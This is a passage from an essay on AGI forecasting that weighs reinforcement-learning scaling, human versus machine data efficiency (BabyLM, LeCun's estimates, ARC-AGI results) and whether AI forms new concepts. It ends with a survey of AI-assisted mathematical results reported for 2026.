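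The older trend isn't a clean measure of imitation either. It includes models trained on human ratings, and better algorithms contributed to it throughout. It was also uneven. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score among non-reasoning models barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then rose 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5, nearly as fast as reasoning models have improved since. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the flat first year may partly reflect measurement error. But if non-reasoning models were already speeding up, the older trend line is too shallow, and the table overstates how much the newer methods contributed.

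An earlier analysis by Epoch AI raises the same doubt. In it, Epoch AI dated the speed-up in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in METR's time horizons to October. Companies may already have been using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they sold models that reason at length, or the data may be too sparse to identify the month. The analysis put the older pace at about 8 points a year, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. At that pace, the share of the rise above the older trend falls from 62% to 53%.

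Gains since September 2024 have been larger than the older trend would have produced. The excess makes up somewhat more than half of them, and nobody has worked out how much each possible cause contributed to it. We also can't say how much of the rest came from imitation, so the data don't support a precise estimate of how much recent progress comes from imitating people.

They do weaken the case against extrapolating. In Benson-Tilsen's analogy, a gate on another tributary has opened. He allowed for this in 2025, but said that anyone relying on that possibility no longer had evidence solid enough to justify 60% within five years. Reasoning models were then less than a year old, and it was reasonable to doubt that they would keep improving so fast. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often set his forecasts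 halfway between it and the slower one. Those forecasts were too low because AI stayed on the faster trend.

A forecaster who extends today's trend is therefore relying less on the stock of human text than Benson-Tilsen's analogy suggests. But reinforcement learning may have limits of its own. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare using more computing for reinforcement learning with letting the finished model think for longer. He found that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times as much thinking. If the same relation holds for smaller changes, ten times as much reinforcement learning is equivalent to only about three times as much thinking.

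Companies could afford such increases at first because they had been spending very little on reinforcement learning. Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon. Most further gains from this approach would then have to come from longer thinking, which customers would pay for every time they used the model. Epoch AI replied that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Its capabilities index also showed no sign of a slowdown by June 2026. If Ord is right, the slowdown should come once reinforcement learning makes up most of the cost of training a model, because companies then can't increase spending on it tenfold without increasing their whole training budget nearly as much.

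## Do people learn from far less data than AI, and does it matter?

No one in this debate denies that children learn to talk, argue and tell jokes from a tiny fraction of the language that goes into a language model. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that models needed far more data than a person does to gain the abilities that look human, so those abilities are weak evidence that anyone has worked out how to build a mind that keeps improving. In an exchange with him, Abram Demski agreed that timelines should be longer if deep learning keeps needing this much data, but he doesn't expect it to.

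The gap might also be a practical obstacle, because a system that needs a million examples can't learn a job that provides only ten. This claim is separate from Benson-Tilsen's, because present methods could lack something important about learning and still do most jobs if there is enough data.

### How big is the gap?

The usual estimate of how many words a child hears comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about that many words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the rules for the fourth round and keeps the two standard limits of 100 million and 10 million words. A child in a talkative home hears roughly 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while a child in a quiet home may hear a quarter of that.

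A training run of 10^26 operations, the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would use about 18 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb in the previous section. That is 13.5 trillion words, or 135,000 times the child's total. Someone listening to ordinary speech day and night would need 170,000 years to hear that many. With a hundred tokens per parameter instead of twenty, the run would use about 300,000 times the child's total. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which falls within this range.

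But children don't learn only from words. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a well-known estimate of what they see. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun first supposed that each carries ten bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

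LeCun compared the child's data with that of a model trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text and concluded that the child had received fifty times as much. Today's 18 trillion tokens come to about 7 × 10^13 bytes, which reduces the ratio to about sixteen. LeCun later lowered his estimate of the child's input to one byte per fibre per second, which makes the two amounts nearly equal.

This is a good reason not to treat the 135,000 figure as conclusive, but it proves less than LeCun wants. Most of what the eyes send is nearly the same as what they sent a moment earlier, and a byte of visual data about wallpaper is less useful than a byte of a physics textbook. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people can act on only about ten bits of information a second, however much their senses deliver. At that rate, the four-year-old has used about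 70 megabytes. If a character of English contains about one bit of information, as researchers often assume, the model's text contains 125,000 times as much information as the child has used, which is close to the original 135,000.

Children born blind learn to speak and reason without any visual input. They still have touch and hearing, and they choose what to investigate, which no model does during pretraining. The quantity of a child's experience therefore doesn't seem to be essential, and perhaps its quality makes up for hearing far fewer words than a model is trained on.

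### Does evolution count as earlier training?

A newborn's brain already has structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Some people argue that a fair comparison with AI should count that evolution as part of human training.

Suppose our ancestors took in data at an average of a thousandth of the rate that LeCun's lower estimate gives for a child's eyes. I invented this figure to show the scale. A single line of ancestors going back 500 million years would then have received 1.4 × 10^19 bytes, about 200,000 times as much as the model's training text, so by this accounting people learn less efficiently than the model.

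| What counts as the person's data | Amount | Model's text in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard by about age thirteen | 100 million words | 135,000 times as much |
| Signals from the eyes by age four, LeCun's first estimate | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | one-sixteenth as much |
| The same, LeCun's later estimate | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes | about 60% as much |
| Signals from the eyes of a line of ancestors | 1.4 × 10^19 bytes | one 200,000th as much |
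| The genome | 7.5 × 10^8 bytes | about 100,000 times as much |

The last row is the problem for this argument. A baby can biologically inherit only as much of its ancestors' experience as fits in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, and each can be one of four, so it holds six billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. Natural selection seems to preserve less than a tenth of it. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so even the full genome has only one bit for every 16,000 or so of them. The genome can't list their strengths the way a file lists a trained network's parameters.

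Most of what people are good at is also too recent for evolution to have prepared them for it. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and computer programming is less than a century old.

However, a genome can specify how to wire a brain, what a baby should find interesting, and how to change a synapse after a surprise. Short instructions can produce something much larger, just as the code that trains a language model is very small compared with the trained model.

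Benson-Tilsen would probably welcome this answer, because a compact recipe for learning quickly is what he means by algorithmic ideas. Counting evolution as earlier training explains why people learn so fast, but it doesn't remove the difference between people and AI and, if anything, suggests that there is something specific to find.

The recipe's size limits how much there is to find, but even a short recipe can be hard to find, like the combination to a safe.

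Another use of the analogy is more favorable to AI. If pretraining plays the role of both evolution and childhood, we should compare an adult with a trained model, rather than a child with an untrained network, and measure how much experience each needs to learn something neither has seen before.

### People and machines on unfamiliar tasks

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum ran an experiment of this kind in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A person or program saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to pick out the same character, in someone else's handwriting, from a set of twenty. People got 4.5% wrong, while an ordinary deep network got 13.5% wrong, even after training on other alphabets.

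Their own program got only 3.3% wrong. They had built in the idea that people draw characters with pen strokes, so it looked for a sequence of strokes that could have produced the example. For years, critics of deep learning cited this result as proof that neural networks lacked something. It also showed that a machine could learn from one example if people gave it the right assumptions, but people had to work out those assumptions separately for each kind of problem.

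The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to make that impossible. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns one grid in each pair into the other, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old rules helps only a little.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people took the private test of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, but it doesn't show that an ordinary person would solve them all.

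In 2025, sceptics had good reason to cite these puzzles. Demski named them as something people did well and language models didn't. That December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and that a more elaborate system built around another model reached 54%. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, and models from Google and Anthropic were within four points.

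ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and was supposed to be much harder for machines. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI.

That lead lasted less than six months.

| Test | How people did | AI, earlier | AI, late 2026 |
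|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | two people scored 97% and 98% | | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | at least two people solved each puzzle | 37.6% to 54% (December 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | people could finish every game | 0.26% (March 2026) | 100%, or 81.2% if the model can keep only its notes |

ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on learning from little data, because it counts how many actions a player takes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public who played the games before the launch, using the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games, because it thought AI would have to explore more.

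The human standard was also fairly high, because people who gave up on a level didn't count towards its median. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that nine of thirteen players finished every level of the game tu93, but only two of twelve finished every level of sp80.

Scores depend heavily on what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup's memory limits in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes tripled the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the gap remains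 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 100% with the extra memory and 70.3% without it, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%.

The higher scores seem to me the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one action to the next. ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should manage with notes alone. Either way, the score above 80% under the stricter condition is far higher than 0.26%.

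The companies may well have trained their models on similar games, since they knew what the games looked like and can generate any number of them. No outsider can measure how much this helped. But the people had also practised, through years of video games and experience with real objects that move and block each other. And players still had to discover the rules of the hidden games while playing.

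How this happens is easier to see in an open system. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built agents that run on a Chinese open model and test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files to reread later. Nobody trained the network on the test games, so the system learned about them only through its context and those files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card.

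Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, not to any single component. If that is typical, this kind of fast learning didn't require one great insight, which fits Demski's picture of research better than Benson-Tilsen's.

GPT-6 Astra is still inefficient in other respects. Its best run cost about $19,000. People received about $13 for each game they tried, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses in a whole 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents as electricity. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize says Astra's result doesn't show that it is an AGI. But the result does show that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game from about as little experience as a person needs, or less. As recently as spring 2026, many people would have called that impossible for this kind of system.

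### Training on a child's worth of words

None of this tells us whether a network can do without the trillions of words beforehand. BabyLM tests that directly, at least for language.

Its main tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs by the gate bark" and "the dogs by the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Models trained on small amounts of text have done surprisingly well on these tests. The organisers of the first round reported in 2023 that the winning designs outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

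Even so, the gap had not closed. Grammar is one of the easiest things to learn from text because every sentence is an example of it, whereas few sentences explain how a kidney works. A model can learn nearly everything about subject–verb agreement from 100 million words, and the next trillion will hardly improve its score.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the challenge and related studies, and found that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally remain below human level, even on grammar. Training models on the sort of language children hear, rather than ordinary text, had mixed effects, and ordering the material from simple to complex didn't reliably help.

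They also found that the budgets are more generous than they look:

- Most of the models went through their text between three and ten times. The first two rounds had no limit, and later ones allow ten passes. At ten passes, 100 million words become a billion words of exposure. The organisers argued that people can also go back over what they remember hearing, but Bazin and colleagues think they never justified this.
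- The text is often nothing like what a child hears. Speech to children made up about a tenth of the 2024 winner's training data. A third of the data came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories.
- In the 2025 round, the winner with the 10-million-word budget used no speech to children at all.

A much larger language model wrote the Cosmopedia collection, so a model trained on it benefits indirectly from all the text the larger model was trained on. The word count doesn't include that text.

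BabyLM's rules also leave computing power unlimited, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. This makes them relevant to anyone who expects companies to run short of text before chips. The study uses BabyLM's conditions to test recursive transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly. This lets them do more computation on each word without having more parameters.

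In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied how much a developer could get out of a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens of web pages, or about 150 million words, which is not far from the number a child encounters. Using a bigger network and going over the text more times soon fails because the network starts memorising the pages. They prevented this with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero during training. The best setting was about thirty times the usual one, and with it performance kept improving as the networks got bigger.

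They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one very large network. They estimated that, with unlimited computing, all these methods combined would match the standard approach trained on 5.17 times as much text. A single network trained to imitate the group kept 83% of the benefit from averaging at an eighth of the group's size.

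Demski suggested that models learn inefficiently partly because they are small, like a parrot trained on the whole internet, and that the problem might fade as they grow. Kim and colleagues' results support this, since their larger networks learned more from the same text once the researchers had found the right setting.

But the improvement is about fivefold, and closing the 135,000-fold gap would take seven roughly independent improvements of that size. The fivefold estimate already assumes unlimited computing power, so buying more chips won't produce the other six.

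Some of the fastest progress has come on the ARC puzzles, where a few researchers deliberately avoid using internet text. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 another network trained from scratch, with only 76 million parameters, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. This may not be a fivefold improvement in learning from the same data, because the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles and the second network may have trained on a large number of artificial ones. It still suggests that researchers who work on learning from less data make progress.

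### What Demski and Benson-Tilsen make of BabyLM

Demski says that he moved away from thinking the data gap was fundamental when he read about BabyLM. He says a few changes to the network's design and more passes over the text were enough to match GPT-2 with the amount of data a human learns from. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on about 40 gigabytes of web pages, or roughly seven billion words. If he is right, researchers have reduced the data needed for that level about seventyfold. He expects AI companies to use similar methods when they run short of text, and thinks that models might then generalise better too.

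Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed: "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?"

A thirteen-year-old who has heard 100 million words can follow the plot of a film, catch a friend in a lie and learn algebra, whereas GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs that became incoherent after a few sentences. Training a network to match GPT-2 on as many words as a child hears shows that GPT-2 used its data inefficiently, but it doesn't show that any network can do what the child does.

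However, Demski was arguing that the gap can shrink, not that anyone had closed it. If deep learning inherently needed so much data, several small teams on academic budgets shouldn't have been able to reduce that need so much within a few years while still using deep learning. His evidence counts against the claim that this kind of network *can't* learn from little data, whereas Benson-Tilsen's reply concerns the claim that it soon will.

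I think BabyLM supports a modest version of Demski's view. The winning models match GPT-2 on grammar and some simple tests of understanding, but much less clearly on knowledge or reasoning, and some of them had help from larger models. So the true reduction in training data is probably smaller than seventyfold for most abilities. The models are also still far from matching a thirteen-year-old, and BabyLM gives no reason to think that the same few tricks will get them there.

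### Three hundred times less data

Benson-Tilsen also predicted that no model would soon match the language models of its day with 300 times less data. He later suggested a threshold of 1,000 or 3,000 times.

If the leading model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, those thresholds would limit a rival to 60 billion, 18 billion and 6 billion tokens. No published model appears to have matched the leading systems in every area with any of these amounts, so the prediction has held up so far.

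Some models are partial exceptions. BabyLM's first winners, trained on over 10,000 times less text, beat much larger models on the challenge's own tests. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes phi-1, a programming model that Microsoft researchers trained on about seven billion tokens. On a standard test, it beat StarCoder, which was trained on about a trillion. Phi-1 used roughly 140 times less data, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written part of it. Using the prediction as a test therefore requires deciding beforehand whether text from another model counts. It clearly shouldn't if the question is whether a machine can learn as a child does.

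Raising the threshold to 1,000 or 3,000 made Benson-Tilsen's prediction harder to refute, since a model now has to be ten times as efficient to do so. But even 3,000 is far below 135,000, so a child could still meet the threshold.

The prediction deserves only limited credit for coming true, though. AI companies had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful, and a company that found a way to learn ten times as much from each page would normally apply it to all its pages to release a better model, rather than use less data to make an equally good one. So the prediction might have held even if methods had improved a great deal. It was also a poor guide to what AI could do, since models went from failing at ARC-AGI-2 to scoring nearly perfectly while the prediction remained true.

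### Does AI need to learn as efficiently as people?

People remain far better than machines at learning from little text. It doesn't follow that AGI is far off.

As Faisal notes, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Those mathematicians all learned mathematics from vastly less text than Claude did, but their greater efficiency did not lead them to a proof.

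A developer also has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. If a model trained on 13.5 trillion words does useful work for just 135,000 people, its training data comes to 100 million words per person, the same amount one child learns from.

Copies of an AI can also gather experience in parallel. Suppose a person gets good at some job in ten years, and an AI needs a thousand times as much practice, or 10,000 years. A hundred thousand copies working at human speed would collect that in about five weeks. The developer would then have to train a new version on the results. Programming, bookkeeping and customer service easily provide enough cases for that many copies to practise on.

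For running a central bank, there aren't. The world has fewer than 200 central banks, most of them set interest rates about eight times a year, and the effects of each decision take a year or more to appear. A hundred thousand copies would have nothing to practise on. The same goes for:

- choosing the direction of a ten-year research programme
- treating a disease that only a few hundred people have
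- handling a diplomatic crisis between countries that have never had one
- starting a field of science, where the first person to work on it has no examples at all.

In all of these, the cases are few or slow, and nobody can simulate them well enough to make more. Where developers know the rules, as in chess or formal mathematics, they can generate as much training data as they want. Much scientific work falls in between, because a laboratory can run thousands of quick experiments on cells but can't speed up a five-year trial in patients.

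People don't learn such jobs from many examples either. Central bankers, for instance, see few recessions, so they rely on what they learned elsewhere and adjust as events unfold. That is much closer to playing an unfamiliar game than to pretraining. If the efficiency GPT-6 Astra showed in ARC-AGI-3 carries over to work like this, the inefficiency of pretraining hardly matters. But ARC-AGI-3 games respond at once to every move and follow fixed rules, while an economy responds with delays and in ways that change over time, so good scores in the games are only weak evidence that a model could manage an economy.

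How much this should lengthen a timeline depends on what the forecaster means by AGI. A system could meet the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition and still be bad at some of the work where examples are scarce. Such a system would have more trouble meeting Benson-Tilsen's definition, which depends on working out new things, because there is never much data at the limits of current knowledge.

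## Can AI form new concepts, or only use those people have written down?

Where there is no data to learn from, a system has to come up with ideas itself. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks the argument about AGI is really about this ability, and in 2025 he thought language models had hardly any of it. Since then, AI has settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Few sceptics or forecasters expected this. How far it refutes him depends on what the AI contributed to the solutions and what people contributed.

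### Copying an idea and working it out

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between copying an idea from somebody and working it out yourself, which he calls getting it originarily. In his example, before children learn the word "chair", they have climbed on chairs, fallen off them and perhaps found that an upturned bucket will do instead, so the word attaches to an idea they already have. He grants that words help people think and pass ideas on, but he believes children do most of their learning originarily, and that language models and image generators don't.

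As Benson-Tilsen says, an originary idea needn't be new to the world, since every child works out the idea of a chair again. But a new idea has to be originary, because there was nobody to copy it from. Nobody can tell whether a model worked out its idea of a chair or copied it, because its training data is full of references to chairs. Outsiders can instead check his claim by looking for ideas that a model had before anyone else.

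To form a new concept, an AI has to produce a new idea, not just a new answer. Demski points out that a calculator can multiply two numbers nobody has multiplied before, but nobody would call that creative.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks the concepts that models do have are mostly "in the data". On his account, more training gives a model more of the concepts its text contains, but this takes a great many examples. A model can combine its concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, within limits, but he thinks the concepts themselves don't grow. People rebuild theirs when an unfamiliar case requires it, as mathematicians did when they extended "number" from counting sheep to fractions, then to negative numbers, then to the square roots of negative numbers. In his view, a trained model reaches a point where it can't recognise or use a new analogy, and reaches it well before a person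 would. He doesn't think continual training would help if it were like today's training.

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with something unfamiliar. Demski thinks language models have mostly crystallised intelligence and a little fluid intelligence. He understood Benson-Tilsen to think they had no fluid intelligence, but Benson-Tilsen replied that a trained model probably has "a tiny but nonzero amount". So they disagree about how much fluid intelligence the models have and whether it will grow.

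Demski expects a model that trains on harder and harder theorems to form new concepts, because it will eventually run out of theorems it can prove with familiar techniques. To keep improving, it will have to invent abstractions to suit each problem as it reasons, so its concepts would change even while its parameters stayed fixed.

Benson-Tilsen also has a rule of thumb, which is that what AI produces can be at most two of these three things:

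- interesting, meaning new and useful
- superhuman, meaning better than people can do
- general, meaning that it comes from an understanding that really applies across different fields.

AlphaZero fits the rule well. Its chess was interesting and superhuman, but it understood nothing except board games.

### Connecting the Dots

Demski's main evidence that models can form concepts was an experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extra training, called fine-tuning, on thousands of short documents that each contained one clue. In one task, the clues were mostly distances. A document might give the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't simply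 match them to figures it had memorised.

Then they asked the model what City 50337 was, without including any of the clues in the prompt or letting it reason in writing first. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average across Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. It could also answer questions that depended on knowing the city. Asked to pick a local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a 57% probability.

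Another task used 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. The model was trained only on individual input-output pairs, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6. Afterwards it could often write the function as computer code, which for this example would divide by three and round down. It could also work out an input from an output, although it was trained only in the other direction. It handled rules such as "add 883", which can't be common in ordinary text, but did worse on rules that combined multiplication and addition. In the hardest version, the researchers mixed two unnamed functions together, and the model did poorly, though better than chance.

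Demski concluded that models can produce explicit knowledge that their training data doesn't contain. He suggested that AI might eventually reach what he calls the inductive closure of human knowledge: everything people could infer by generalising from what they know, then everything that follows from those generalisations, and so on. He thought this limit was higher than the limit of deduction alone.

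Benson-Tilsen thought the experiment had left out the important part, because the model already had the ideas of Paris and of dividing by three, and fine-tuning only connected them to a new label. In his example, this would be a child learning the word "chair" rather than forming the idea of one. He suspected that Demski had skimmed the abstract and believed too much of it. Demski, who had talked to one of the researchers, complained that Benson-Tilsen was moving the goalposts. He later decided that they disagreed more about the word "creative" than about the paper.

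A follow-up study of these two tasks supports Benson-Tilsen. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. A network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called a vector. In many cases, fine-tuning did little more than add the same vector every time. When the researchers instead trained a single vector and added it wherever the city's code name appeared, the model could often correctly answer questions about the city without fine-tuning.

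One fixed vector has little room for a new concept, so the researchers suggest that the model already had a representation of the city and that the vector pushed it towards that representation. They call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", and one of their results fits it poorly. The obvious vector to add is the difference between the model's representations of "London" and of the code name. This also works, at least in the network's early layers, but the vectors learned in training look almost nothing like it and differ from one training run to the next.

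Benson-Tilsen seems to be right about what the experiment showed. It was also a very inefficient way to recognise Paris. The model had 5,045 clues about each city, while a person with a globe could manage with about three exact distances, since each one puts the city somewhere on a circle and three circles will normally meet at a single point. (The researchers didn't try to keep the number of clues down.)

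But working out which familiar idea explains thousands of scattered clues is still a kind of discovery. A doctor who realises that a patient's odd symptoms add up to a known disease has found out something nobody knew, without inventing a concept. And the experiment could hardly have shown the model forming a new concept. The researchers needed to know the right answers beforehand to mark the model's, so every answer was something people already had a name for.

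### Two predictions

Demski asked for concrete predictions, and Benson-Tilsen repeated some that he had posted under his earlier essay. Two of them concern new ideas. He thought that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't:

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as the ones human mathematicians come up with
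- do insightful science on their own.

Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to offer these predictions because he thinks people often demand a test instead of trying to understand a claim that is still hard to put into words. The predictions are still useful, because neither depends on a benchmark that a company could train for, and mathematicians can judge the first for themselves. But people could disagree about what counts as "many", "insightful" and "on their own". He also didn't predict that AI would fail to prove hard theorems, so a proof wouldn't refute him unless it also contained a new concept.

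### From literature searches to the Riemann hypothesis

AI's contributions to mathematics became more original over about a year. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Scientific American reported that AI had helped get about 100 of them marked as solved in the months after October 2025. In most cases, a model found a solution that somebody had already published. In many others, models combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two, a model produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human help.

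In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. In a note that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Knuth called this a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving". That spring, according to Physics World, a model solved an Erdős problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years. They had all started from Erdős's probabilistic framing of it. The model started from a different point, and its solution took less than a page.

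Around the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. The same month, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* covered an advance by Claude on the distribution of prime numbers and said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution, but a proof came in November.

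In 2025, Benson-Tilsen asked what could justify expecting AI to move from familiar tasks to ones that need new ideas. There was little evidence then that it would. By the end of 2026, AI had progressed steadily toward such tasks for a year, at least in mathematics.

#### How AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that obeys them can start out moving smoothly and then develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

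On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which is evidence that AI can form new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof that AI had found up to then. A computer has checked every step of the proof using the proof language Lean, so any remaining dispute about the result is not over its correctness.

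The company described its method in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had a new internal model that was doing unusually well in mathematics, so they set teams of AI agents to work on all the problems still open, and on some easier ones. They gave the teams different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, and had some try to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others that it can break down.

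One of the easier problems was the same question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They encouraged the teams to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each team and share them among the teams. The successful team had about 10,000 agents and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion tokens, or nearly 100 billion words. Presumably most of these came from failed attempts.

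The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The prize rules allow such a force, and this proof needs one because a fluid at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

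#### Four more results

Four more major results followed between late October and early December.

OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle round.

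On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Three days later, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points in a network. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers had sought an algorithm with both properties for decades.

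On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, December 2026). The problem concerns operators, rules that send each point of an infinite-dimensional space to another point. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on a certain standard kind of space must send all the points in some smaller part of the space to points in that same part, and the paper constructs an operator that doesn't.

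| Result | Who posed the question | Who supplied the approach | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | mathematicians, on the Clay list since 2000 | OpenAI's agents, with staff directing them and passing ideas between teams | a fluid motion that breaks down |
| Local smoothing | mathematicians, in 1991 | OpenAI's models | a proof that also settles two other conjectures |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 | Alpöge at first, and Claude more and more towards the end | a proof of 17 million lines, then a version of 76,000 |
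| Minimum spanning tree | computer scientists, decades ago | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for the main ideas | an algorithm that three experts have simplified and explained |
| Invariant subspace | mathematicians, decades ago | an internal Anthropic model | a five-page counterexample |

### Whose ideas were they?

People posed all five questions and had spent decades showing they were worth answering. For instance, mathematicians already knew that a proof of the local smoothing conjecture would settle the other two conjectures.

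The best evidence that AI supplied new ideas comes from the spanning tree algorithm. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). They describe their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying, although specialists would normally want credit for solving a famous problem in their field.

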